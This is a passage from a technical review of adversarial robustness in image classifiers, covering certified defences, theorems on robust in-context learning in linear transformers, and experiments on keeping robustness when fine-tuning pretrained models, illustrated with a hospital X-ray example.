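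*LipNeXt* (2026) criticises smoothing for needing thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image and for its chance of issuing a false certificate. Existing methods usually keep that chance below 0.1%, which *LipNeXt* calls too high for security-critical uses. The number of passes is the stronger objection, because the chance of error can be made much smaller with little loss of radius. With 10,000 copies and $\sigma=0.5$, the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 1.60 at 99.9% confidence, and about 1.50 if the allowed chance of error is one in a million.

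*LipNeXt* instead uses a network with a known limit on how fast its output can change with its input. Its certificates are deterministic and require no sampling, but the developer has to build the limit into the network from the start, so the method does not work on an existing base model. For a new base model, it would provide the proven maximum shift in the representation that the margin test lacks. If the representation never moves further than the input does, an attacker with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.4 can shift it by at most 0.4. The two-class X-ray with a margin of 0.5 would then have a true certificate, as would any image with a margin above 0.4 under any linear head later fitted to the model.

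## Proofs that one model can be robust on unseen tasks

Two theoretical papers give a reason to expect that a model trained to resist attacks on some tasks will resist them on others. The guarantees above don't address this; they bound what an attacker can do to a finished model. Both papers study transformers that adapt to new tasks through in-context learning, and the attacker may alter the query (the new case to be classified) but not the labelled examples. Kumano and colleagues proved the first such result in 2025, for a very small model. In 2026, Kumano alone proved a much stronger one, in which the error under attack approaches the lowest that any classifier could reach.

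### A single layer that learns which features to trust

Kumano and colleagues divide the features of an input into two main kinds. Robust features separate the classes strongly enough for a person to notice, as shape often does. Non-robust features are faint but still carry information about the class, as some textures do. An attacker limited to small perturbations can reverse a non-robust feature but barely weaken a robust one.

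In the pretraining tasks, an input is a list of $d$ features with a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One feature, the robust one, equals the label. The others have the same sign as the label, with sizes spread evenly between 0 and some $\lambda$ below 1. There are $d$ tasks, each with a different robust feature. No fixed linear classifier can be robust on all of them, because weights that favour feature 3, for example, are wrong for tasks where feature 3 is small. The model has to identify the robust feature from each task's examples.

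The model is a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, a nonlinear step in ordinary attention. Write $z_n=(x_n,y_n)$ for an example with its label and $z=(x,0)$ for the query, whose label is missing. With $N$ examples, the score is

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p^\top z_n)\,(z_n^\top Q\,z),$$

where pretraining sets the vector $p$ and the matrix $Q$. Kumano and colleagues restrict their entries to between 0 and 1 and solve for the best values exactly. The vector $p$ turns out to be all ones in both ordinary and adversarial pretraining, so the difference lies in $Q$.

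After ordinary pretraining, every entry of $Q$ that acts on the query's features is 1, so the score adds up those features with equal weights, and the examples affect only its overall scale. After adversarial pretraining at a suitable radius, $Q$ is the identity matrix on the features. The weight on feature $i$ is then the average over the examples of $s_n x_{n,i}$, where $s_n$ is the sum of the entries of $z_n$. This sum normally has the same sign as the label, so features that follow the label more strongly get larger weights.

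Suppose a new task has one robust feature with an average size of 160 brightness levels and 100 non-robust features with an average size of 8, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 16. If the classifier weights all features equally, the evidence for the correct class is $160+100\times8=960$, and the attacker can remove $101\times16=1{,}616$, which flips the answer. If it weights them in proportion to their average sizes, the evidence is $160^2+100\times8^2=32{,}000$, and the attacker can remove only $16\times(160+800)=15{,}360$, so the answer stays correct. Equal weights fail with more than 18 non-robust features, while proportional weights fail only with more than 360.

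The theorems generalize this pattern. Let $\alpha$ be the typical size of a robust feature and $\beta$ that of a non-robust one, and let the attacker's radius be close to $\beta$. Up to constant factors, the ordinarily pretrained model is vulnerable once the ratio of non-robust to robust features exceeds $\alpha/\beta$, while the adversarially pretrained model stays robust until that ratio reaches $(\alpha/\beta)^2$. For sizes of 160 and 8, these thresholds are 20 and 400. The new task can differ quite a lot from the pretraining tasks, since it may have several robust features as well as features that carry no information about the label.

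Kumano and colleagues bound the expected margin, which is the average of the label times the score under the worst permitted attack. A positive expected margin doesn't guarantee good accuracy. If 40% of inputs had a margin of 10 and the rest had a margin of −1, the expected margin would be 3.4, but the classifier would get 60% of its answers wrong.

The single layer also limits the model. When the attack in pretraining is too strong, the best parameters are all zero and the model outputs zero for every input. With very many features, this already happens at a radius near $\lambda/2$, the average size of a faint feature. On these tasks, a classifier that uses the sign of the largest feature would withstand changes of up to half the robust feature's size, but one layer of linear attention cannot compute this rule.

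Results on real images were mixed. Kumano and colleagues tested every pair of classes in three small datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial pretraining raised average robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 21% to 34% and lowered clean accuracy from 68% to 64%. A robust accuracy of 34% is poor, because a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on two equally common classes, with or without an attack. However, the attack radius of 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels) was large.

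### Gaussian tasks that differ by a rotation

Kumano replaces the two kinds of feature with a continuous range and the single layer with $L$ layers of linear attention. An input with label $y$ has the form

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

The vector $a$ holds $d$ hidden features. Their means $\mu$ measure how strongly each one separates the classes, and their covariance $\Sigma$ measures how much they vary. The matrix $U$ is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection), drawn anew for each task. The two classes therefore form two clouds of points, centred at $U\mu$ and $-U\mu$. The clouds have the same shape and are the same distance apart in every task, but their orientation changes, and the model has to infer it from the examples.

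The attacker may move the query by any $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|_2\le R=\varepsilon\sqrt d$, the length of a change of $\varepsilon$ to every coordinate. The radius $R$ must be smaller than $\|\mu\|$, because otherwise the attacker could bring the two centres together and make the classes indistinguishable.

To judge the transformer, Kumano compares it with the robust Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier under attack for someone who knows $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $U$. A rotation changes no lengths, so we can leave $U$ out of the calculation and work with the hidden features directly. A linear classifier with weights $h$ gives the correct class an average score of $\mu^\top h$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma h}$. The attacker does most damage by moving the query straight against $h$, which lowers that score by $R\|h\|$. The error under attack is therefore

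$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu^\top h-R\|h\|}{\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma h}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(-t)$ is the probability that a normal variable falls more than $t$ standard deviations below its mean. The weights that minimise this error are

$$h_\tau=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{with }\tau\text{ chosen so that }\ \tau\|h_\tau\|=R .$$

If the hidden features vary independently, each feature's weight is its mean divided by the sum of its variance and $\tau$. Without an attacker, $\tau$ is zero and the classifier gives large weights to features that vary little, even if their means are small. As the radius grows from zero towards $\|\mu\|$, $\tau$ increases without limit, so the variances matter less and the weights approach a multiple of $\mu$, which favours the features with the largest means.

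No nonlinear classifier can do better than $h_\tau$. Consider an attacker who moves every point by $\tau h_\tau$ towards the other class, a shift of length exactly $R$. This moves the centres to $\pm(\mu-\tau h_\tau)=\pm\Sigma h_\tau$. For two Gaussian clouds with these centres and covariance $\Sigma$, the best classifier of any kind is linear with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma h_\tau=h_\tau$. Its error is $\Phi(-\sqrt{h_\tau^\top\Sigma h_\tau})$, so every classifier has at least this error against this attack. Substituting $h_\tau$ into the formula for the worst attack gives the same error, so $h_\tau$ is optimal.

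### A worked example with two features

Suppose two independent features have means $\mu=(2,\,0.2)$ and variances of 1 and 0.01. Their standard deviations are then 1 and 0.1, so both means are two standard deviations from zero and the features are equally informative on clean inputs.

With no attacker, the best weights are $(2/1,\ 0.2/0.01)=(2,\,20)$. Setting $\tau=1$ gives $(2/2,\ 0.2/1.01)=(1,\,0.198)$, which has length $\sqrt{1+0.198^2}\approx1.02$. Since $R=\tau\|h_\tau\|$, these are the best weights against an attacker with a radius of about 1.02.

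| | Standard weights (2, 20) | Robust weights (1, 0.198) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the correct class | 2×2 + 0.2×20 = 8 | 2×1 + 0.2×0.198 = 2.04 |
| Standard deviation of the score | √(1×2² + 0.01×20²) = 2.83 | √(1×1² + 0.01×0.198²) = 1.00 |
| Clean error | Φ(−8/2.83) = Φ(−2.83) = 0.23% | Φ(−2.04/1.00) = Φ(−2.04) = 2.1% |
| Score the attacker can remove | 1.02×20.1 = 20.5 | 1.02×1.02 = 1.04 |
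| Error under attack | Φ((20.5−8)/2.83) = Φ(4.42), nearly 100% | Φ(−(2.04−1.04)/1.00) = Φ(−1.00) = 15.9% |

The standard classifier gets half its evidence from the faint feature. An attacker can move that feature from 0.2 to about −0.8, which, with a weight of 20, becomes overwhelming evidence for the wrong class. The robust classifier barely uses the faint feature, which contributes only 0.04 of its average score of 2.04. Dropping the feature entirely would be only slightly worse, with an error of 16.3% under attack.

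### How the layers compute the weights

The transformer has to produce these weights from examples alone, in an unseen rotated space. Its first layer can average $y_nx_n$ over the examples to estimate $U\mu$, the direction that separates the classes. Later layers can multiply this estimate by the average of $x_nx_n^\top$, which contains the task's variances in the same rotated coordinates. The model doesn't need to compute $U$, and the same parameters work for every rotation.

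With unlimited examples, $L$ layers can combine the vectors $\mu,\Sigma\mu,\dots,\Sigma^{L-1}\mu$. The target weights multiply each feature's mean by $1/(v+\tau)$, where $v$ is its variance. Let $r$ be the number of distinct variance levels among the features that carry signal. The model needs a polynomial in $v$ that equals $1/(v+\tau)$ at those $r$ levels. A polynomial of degree at most $r-1$ can pass through any $r$ points with distinct $v$, so $r$ layers are enough.

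The example has two variance levels, so the polynomial is a straight line through $1/2$ at $v=1$ and $1/1.01$ at $v=0.01$. It gives $0.995\,\mu-0.495\,\Sigma\mu=(1,\,0.198)$, which two layers can compute. Kumano's full proof must also show that the layers can produce this particular combination, which it does with parameters that get one variance level right at a time.

Fewer layers can do nearly as well. A single layer can produce weights that are multiples of $\mu$, and in the example these have an error of 16.0% under attack, compared with 15.9% for the best weights.

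### What each kind of pretraining finds

A model that *can* compute the robust weights might still not learn to. Kumano's main theorem says that adversarial pretraining does find them. Suppose the developer pretrains on $T$ tasks with $N$ clean examples each, and the model has at least $r$ layers. On any new task in the family, with $N$ clean examples, its error under attack exceeds the robust Bayes error by an amount of order

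$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N .$$

The constants depend on the dimension, the depth, the radius and the data distribution. The first term reflects what the model learns across tasks, and quadrupling the number of tasks halves it. The second reflects how well the model can infer the new task from $N$ examples. In this bound, more pretraining tasks can't make up for too few examples, or vice versa. Random rotations almost never repeat, so memorised tasks cannot explain the result.

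The second term is $1/N$ instead of the more usual $1/\sqrt N$ because the weights are about $1/\sqrt N$ from the optimum, and near the optimum the excess error grows with the square of the distance.

Ordinary pretraining also converges with unlimited tasks and examples, but to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, the best weights for clean inputs, because it is trained for clean accuracy. Kumano proves that the robust error of these weights exceeds the robust Bayes error by a constant gap whenever there is an attacker and $r$ is at least 2. In the worked example the gap is about 84 percentage points. With only one variance level there is no gap, because the best weights for clean inputs and for attacked inputs are both multiples of $\mu$. The theorem guarantees only that the gap is positive, and the gap could be very small when the variance levels are close together.

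Both theorems assume that training finds the best possible parameters, which practical training may not do. Kumano partly removes this assumption for two-layer models with $r\le2$. If the developer trains only one matrix in the last layer, an idealised form of gradient descent reaches the robust Bayes error as training time and the numbers of tasks and examples all increase. The proof requires the parameters to stay bounded throughout training, and no comparable result exists for deeper models.

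### The price in clean accuracy and examples

The robust classifier in the example makes about nine times as many errors on clean inputs, 2.1% against 0.23%. Kumano proves that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable whenever $r$ is at least 2 and the attacker's radius is positive. Among linear classifiers, clean accuracy and robust accuracy each have only one optimal direction of weights, and the two directions differ, so more data cannot remove the loss. Kumano and colleagues had already found a similar trade-off with their two kinds of feature. If the robust feature is occasionally misleading and the faint ones never are, the ordinary model can use the faint features to override the robust one, while the adversarially pretrained model makes an error whenever the robust feature is misleading.

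Robust prediction can also require many more examples than clean prediction. Kumano considers tasks where $\|\mu\|$ is about $\sqrt d$ and the attacker's radius is smaller by only a constant. For large $d$, a model needs one example to get within a fixed margin of the best clean error, but on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples to get equally close to the best error under attack.

The reason is how much score the classifier can lose and still be accurate. Averaging $N$ examples gives the direction of $\mu$ with a squared angular error of about $1/N$, which lowers the average score by roughly $\sqrt d/N$. On clean inputs the average score is around $\sqrt d$ standard deviations, so even the rough direction from a single example is good enough. The attacker removes all but a constant amount of that score, so the loss from the angular error has to be small compared with a constant, and $N$ has to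 grow like $\sqrt d$. With 10,000 features, the number of examples needed is proportional to $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The hospital's 800 labelled X-rays might be enough, although the proof does not give the constant of proportionality.

### Synthetic and image experiments

Kumano tested the theory on synthetic tasks with $d=100$ and $r=10$, at a radius of 0.8. With 40,000 pretraining tasks and 100,000 examples per task, a ten-layer model essentially reached the robust Bayes error after adversarial pretraining, and a two-layer model came close. The ten-layer model remained far from that error after ordinary pretraining. Because the model is linear in the query, Kumano could compute the worst attack exactly, so these figures don't depend on the strength of an attack algorithm. Each layer had a simplified form that respects rotations and only four trainable numbers, so the test gives little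 evidence of how easily a general transformer would learn the rule.

With only 1,000 pretraining tasks, the ten-layer model's accuracy depended on the number of examples as follows:

| Examples per task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.4% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
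| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

Going from 10 to 100 examples made the ordinary model more accurate on clean inputs and less accurate under attack. The theory predicts this for a model that is getting closer to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but the ordinary model's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 21 points between runs.

The image tests used six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention, which the theorems do not cover. In each task, the model had to tell two classes apart using 50 examples of each, and the ten test classes never appeared in pretraining. Compared with ordinary pretraining, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 object categories, from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it raised robust accuracy from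 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

These are two-class tasks too, so 52.8% is barely better than always giving the same answer. The Caltech-256 result is more encouraging, but the model still got more than a third of attacked images wrong. Part of the weakness may come from the inputs, because Kumano reduced each 64-by-64 image to 512 principal components, which are fixed weighted sums of pixel values. A modern base model would provide far more informative features. The attacker changed the components directly, within an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.26. Changing every pixel value by about five brightness levels gives the same $\ell_2$ norm, so the attack was fairly ordinary in size.

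### Where the proofs stop

All the tasks in Kumano's theorem share the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. For the hospital, this would mean that fractures in X-rays differ from the background by exactly the same amount, and with the same variability, as cats differ from dogs in the pretraining photographs, only in another direction. Real tasks surely don't fit this description. Kumano says the next step for theory is to study tasks with their own means and covariances, and notes that nobody knows whether robust pretraining is useful at the scale of modern foundation models.

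*Provable Adversarial Robustness in In-Context Learning* (Zhang, 2026) bounds the worst-case performance of linear transformers when new tasks come from a different distribution than the pretraining tasks. The bound applies within a given Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. "Adversarial" here refers to the shift between tasks, so the result does not guarantee robustness to altered images.

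The proofs also assume that the examples are clean, but in-context learning lets an attacker tamper with the examples as well as the input being classified. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that predict a number instead of a class. It proves that an attacker can make an ordinarily trained one-layer linear transformer output any number by replacing a single example. The output is a sum with one term per example, and it depends linearly on each label, so one extreme label can change it to any value. The attacker can make changes of any size, and a hospital could reject an absurd label. But the attack also works with an ordinary-looking label if the attacker can choose the example's features freely.

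Larger GPT-2-style transformers were also vulnerable, though adversarial training helped them considerably. Models that Anwar and colleagues trained against a few altered examples also resisted attacks that altered more. Even truthful examples can mislead a model if they closely resemble the query but belong to the other class. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* analyses this case and finds that deeper linear transformers resist it better. A hospital can rule out deliberate tampering of both kinds if it controls its own example set, but not if it collects examples from outside clinics.

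The guarantees depend on the parameters staying fixed. Kumano and colleagues worked out what happens to their one-layer model if a user fine-tunes it on clean data from a new task. Training only $p$ leaves $p$ at all ones and preserves the robustness. The robustness is lost if only $Q$ is trained, because this returns $Q$ to the matrix that ordinary pretraining produces.

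## Experiments with ordinary training on the new task

Kumano's guarantees hold for a model whose parameters stay fixed, but developers of image classifiers usually train some of them. The method that takes the least computation is clean adaptation, which is ordinary training on unperturbed examples from the new task. In experiments, real networks keep their robustness after some updates and lose it after others, as the one-layer model does.

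### New heads on robust features

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Ali Shafahi and colleagues first separated the effect of retraining from the effect of a new task. They took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, reset its last block of layers to random values, and retrained that block on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on through all 17. Retraining the last one or two blocks slightly raised robust accuracy above the original 45.8%, but as they retrained more blocks, robust accuracy suddenly dropped. Because the task never changed, the retraining must have caused the loss, which suggests that the robustness came from the earlier layers.

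They then moved to new tasks, training only a new linear head and keeping every other layer fixed. With a robust base trained on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 72.1% clean accuracy and 17.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. With an ordinary base, these figures were 83.1% and 0%. They also split the classes of CIFAR-100 into halves and trained a robust base on one half. A new head for the same half had a robust accuracy of 25.2%. A head for the unfamiliar half had 15.9%, more than a third lower, even though the images came from the same collection.

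The hospital would more likely start from an ImageNet model. Shafahi and colleagues trained one at 5/255. Its accuracy under attack was 27% on ImageNet and 22.7% on CIFAR-10 after they fitted a new head. Comparing these figures overstates how much robustness the model kept, because choosing among ten classes is easier than choosing among a thousand, though they describe the result as keeping most of it. The same architecture adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 53.1%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 15.2% with a new head and 29.5% with adversarial training. The classifiers with a new head had about half the robust accuracy of those adversarially trained on the new task, and 6 to 9 points more clean accuracy.

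With very few labelled images per class, the ranking changed. A new head on fixed robust features beat adversarial fine-tuning on both clean and robust accuracy and used about a third of the compute. This result is encouraging for a hospital with 800 X-rays, although X-rays look much less like ImageNet photographs than CIFAR images do.

One of their tests also shows that a larger head can make a model look more robust than it is. When they put a head with five hidden layers on an ordinary ImageNet base, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 rose from 0% to 6.6%. They suspected gradient masking, so they switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which avoids the vanishing gradient by comparing the class scores directly, and accuracy fell back to 0%. Models with larger heads on the robust base stayed robust under the same attack.

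### Penalising drift from the original features

In these experiments, full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy but removed nearly all the robustness. Shafahi and colleagues tried to get some of both by fine-tuning with a penalty on drift. Let $g_0$ be the original robust base model, $g$ the copy that the developer trains and $h$ the new head. The loss for an image $x$ of class $y$ is

$$L\big(h(g(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2 .$$

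A large $\lambda$ holds the representation close to the original, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary full fine-tuning. The developer can compute $g_0(x)$ once for each image and store it, so the penalty adds little computation. For the first half of training only the head changes, and after that all the layers do, at a low learning rate. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Penalty λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (8/255) |
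|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Fixed features, new head | 72.1% | 17.7% |

At $\lambda=0.005$ the classifier gains 7 points of clean accuracy over fixed features and keeps its robustness, but at 86% clean accuracy it loses almost three-quarters of that robustness. The method also doesn't guarantee robustness, because the penalty compares the two models only on clean images. The models could match on every clean image and still differ on attacked ones.

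Later work found less support for the penalty than for the new heads. *CARTL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compared the penalty with a simpler method, freezing the early layers and retraining the last several on ordinary images. At about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was almost zero with the penalty and 18.5% with the simpler method. The simpler method also gave higher clean and robust accuracy in all four other transfers tested.

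### Retraining several layers

Chen and colleagues found that as the developer retrains more blocks, robust accuracy on a new task first rises and then falls, while clean accuracy keeps rising. They attribute the early rise to the improvement in clean accuracy. An image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack, so fixing ordinary mistakes improves both figures. With more retraining, the changes reach the early layers that keep attacked and clean images close together, and robust accuracy falls almost to zero.

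Their own method, CARTL, changes both pretraining and adaptation. During adversarial pretraining, the developer penalizes the distance between the features of each clean image and those of its attacked copy, measured at the last layer that will stay frozen during adaptation. This reduces the kind of shift that the sensitivity score measures. However, the developer must decide before pretraining how many layers users will retrain, which is awkward for a model meant to serve everyone.

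The change to adaptation needs no such foresight. A layer is non-expansive if two inputs never end up further apart after it than before. Stretching multiplies from layer to layer, so if eight layers can each stretch distances by 1.5, a shift of 0.1 can grow to 2.6. After eight non-expansive layers it is still at most 0.1. For each retrained layer, CARTL replaces the weight matrix $W$ with

$$\beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)},\qquad 0<\beta\le 1,$$

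where $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. For convolutional layers the constraint is only approximate. Chen and colleagues compute $\sigma$ from the filters rearranged as a matrix, and a layer with 3-by-3 filters can stretch its input by up to three times that value.

From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with 100-step PGD at 8/255, they report these clean and robust accuracies:

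| Blocks retrained | Plain retraining | Non-expansive retraining | Feature-distance pretraining as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.2% / 25.2% | 83.7% / 26.3% | 85.5% / 28.5% |
| 6 | 86.9% / 25.4% | 86.9% / 28.0% | 87.8% / 30.9% |
| 8 | 90.8% / 18.5% | 90.9% / 30.0% | 91.3% / 29.3% |

Most of the benefit with eight blocks comes from the non-expansive layers, which users can add to any robust base model of this type. But small datasets are a problem. With 5,000 images, a tenth of CIFAR-10, CARTL was only slightly more robust than plain retraining.

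Chen and colleagues also found that a base model may keep changing during training even when the developer has frozen all its weights. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each feature, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a trained scale and shift. The mean and standard deviation are running averages that the software normally keeps updating during training. Freezing these averages in the early layers, along with the scales and shifts in the retrained layers, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 14.4% to 18.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. In transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, it raised robust accuracy from 3.9% to 11.5%. On traffic signs, it raised robust accuracy by 4 points but lowered clean accuracy by the same amount.

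### A replication on small datasets

In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks*, Wünsch (2026) repeated the layer-by-layer experiment on several architectures and reported that about 66% of the robustness survived. Robustness here is the median size of the smallest change that fools the classifier, estimated with 40-step PGD only on images that the classifier gets right without an attack.

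The result is fairly good on handwritten characters. Wünsch moved a seven-layer network from digits to a larger set that includes letters. The median was 0.27 with five layers retrained, compared with 0.405 for the original network, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy was 86.7%, slightly higher than with adversarial training from scratch. Retraining a sixth layer cut the median to 0.07. The rise before this drop cannot come simply from fixing ordinary mistakes, as it could in CARTL, because this measure leaves out misclassified images.

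The 66% is misleading for the transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, because the median covers only images that the network classifies correctly. One network kept 62% of its median, 0.018 against 0.029, but classified only 19.7% of clean images correctly. Half of those, or about 10% of all test images, withstood a change of 0.018. The same architecture adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 had a clean accuracy of 47.1% and a median of 0.021, so about 24% of all images withstood a slightly larger change. Another network, with a clean accuracy of 10.5%, kept its whole median, probably because only the easiest images were left in the sample.

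Some of that weakness may come from the training settings, which Wünsch lacked the resources to tune. Shafahi and colleagues had reached 41.6% clean accuracy with a new head for the same pair of datasets. The time savings are clearer, since adapting the seven-layer network took 104 to 211 seconds and adversarial training from scratch took 6,819 seconds.

### When fine-tuning keeps more robustness than a new head

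The results so far favour changing as little of the base model as possible, but Nern and colleagues found cases where changing more of it works better. They adapted their two robust base models in three ways: linear probing, full fine-tuning, and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Base model, radius | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
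|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% | 95% / 36% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
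| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

With the CIFAR-100 base, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 23 points and lowered robust accuracy by 38 points. With the ImageNet base, fine-tuning on the same images more than doubled robust accuracy. The radii differ between the two bases, but the methods within each row can be compared fairly.

How much the new images differ from the old ones explains much of the reversal. CIFAR-10 resembles CIFAR-100, so features that are stable on one are stable on the other. Fine-tuning destroyed much of this robustness, raising the sensitivity score from 0.98 to 8.9. The ImageNet model's features were already unstable on the enlarged pictures, and fine-tuning lowered the score from 15.7 to 12.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 53.2 to 9.0 on Fashion-MNIST. On Intel Image, which contains photographs of scenes and is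 closer to ImageNet, the choice of method hardly mattered.

Distance is probably not the whole explanation. Linear probing reached 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 128 pixels, which is more than any method achieved at 256. Nern and colleagues did not fine-tune at 128 pixels, so the order of the methods might be different there. Shafahi and colleagues also used a robust ImageNet model, with CIFAR-10 enlarged to 224 pixels, and linear probing gave them 22.7% at 5/255. Nern and colleagues got only 15.8% at 1/255, against a weaker attacker. The two teams used different base models, and this apparently matters as much as the choice of data.

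The hospital can't tell from the table which method suits X-rays. A much higher sensitivity score on its X-rays than on the base model's own images would be a reason to try fine-tuning, but six cases from one paper are too few to establish a rule. The hospital should attack both versions of the fracture classifier before choosing one.

### Better clean accuracy is a different benefit

Robust base models are also known to "transfer better", which usually means that they have higher clean accuracy on the new task. The claim comes from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, and Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning* summarises the results. The researchers adapted many robust and ordinary ImageNet models to 12 tasks and compared the best of each kind. The robust models had higher clean accuracy on 11 tasks with linear probing and on 10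 with full fine-tuning. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 with linear probing, from 60.1% to 81.1%. On most tasks the gain was under 4 points, and with full fine-tuning it was usually about 1 point.

None of these figures measures accuracy under attack. A developer can't tell from a rise in clean accuracy whether a robust model is still robust after fine-tuning. The CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, has 94.2% clean accuracy but only 3.9% robust accuracy.

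Even the gain in clean accuracy depends on the base model. Shafahi and colleagues found that a new head on their robust ImageNet model classified 88.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90.5% for one on an ordinary model. This can be consistent with Microsoft's result, because Shafahi and colleagues used a base model trained at one fairly large radius, while Microsoft reports the best of a large set of models.

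### What an ordinary base model passes on

If the hospital downloads an ordinary model instead, it may get a classifier that is easier to attack than one trained only on its own data. *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) used seven datasets to compare networks trained from scratch with networks that started from an ordinary ImageNet model. On photographs of pets, pretraining raised clean accuracy from 60.6% to 89.8% and lowered accuracy under a very weak PGD attack from 40.2% to 15.7%. On CIFAR-10, pretraining left clean accuracy at about 95% and lowered accuracy under attack from 57.3% to 1.3%.

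To find out where the weakness came from, they used only the pretrained model to compute universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model on most images. These patterns also fooled the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on the networks trained from scratch, so the fine-tuned networks had kept some of the pretrained model's non-robust features. The relative loss of accuracy under attack tended to be larger for datasets less like ImageNet.

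The size of the effect depends heavily on the attack. Under AutoAttack at the same radius, the network trained from scratch on pets kept 5.6% accuracy and the fine-tuned one kept 1.0%, so most of the apparent advantage of training from scratch came from PGD being a weaker attack. On photographs of flowers, the fine-tuned network was more robust, with 11.4% accuracy against 3.5%. Training from scratch kept a large advantage on CIFAR-10 and on a simple set of letters, where it already gave excellent clean accuracy. For a task like the hospital's, with too little data to train from scratch, pretraining probably loses little robustness.

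*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) attributes more of the fragility to the new task. The study tracked an ordinary vision transformer through fine-tuning by seven methods, measuring robustness every 50 steps at first. On Caltech-256, accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%. The paper suggests that the pretrained features are more robust, and that the model learns fragile features as it fits the new data. The universal perturbations are more direct evidence that fragility is inherited, but inheritance alone doesn't explain a decline late in training. Both processes may well contribute.

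Li and colleagues advise monitoring robustness during fine-tuning, because robust accuracy peaks well before clean accuracy and then declines. Accuracy on naturally shifted images, such as sketches, showed no similar decline and closely followed clean accuracy. Updating only the bias terms gave the best trade-off between robust and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while small adapters around the attention layers did best on the harder tasks of Caltech-256 and bird species.

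### Robustness on classes that no one attacked

A universal base model is plausible only if adversarial training teaches something more general than how to protect particular classes. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, tested this by training on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 while attacking the images of only one. Under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, the network's accuracy on the other nine classes was 37.8% when only cats had been attacked during training and 17.1% when only cars had been. It was about zero without any adversarial training.

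The benefit did not depend on how similar the classes were. Attacking images of cats gave 53% robust accuracy on trucks, while attacking images of cars gave 35%. Attacking classes that are hard to classify generally improved robustness more than attacking easy ones, perhaps because the network then has to use more varied features. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, this advantage mostly disappeared, and attacking randomly chosen classes worked about as well as attacking the hardest ones.

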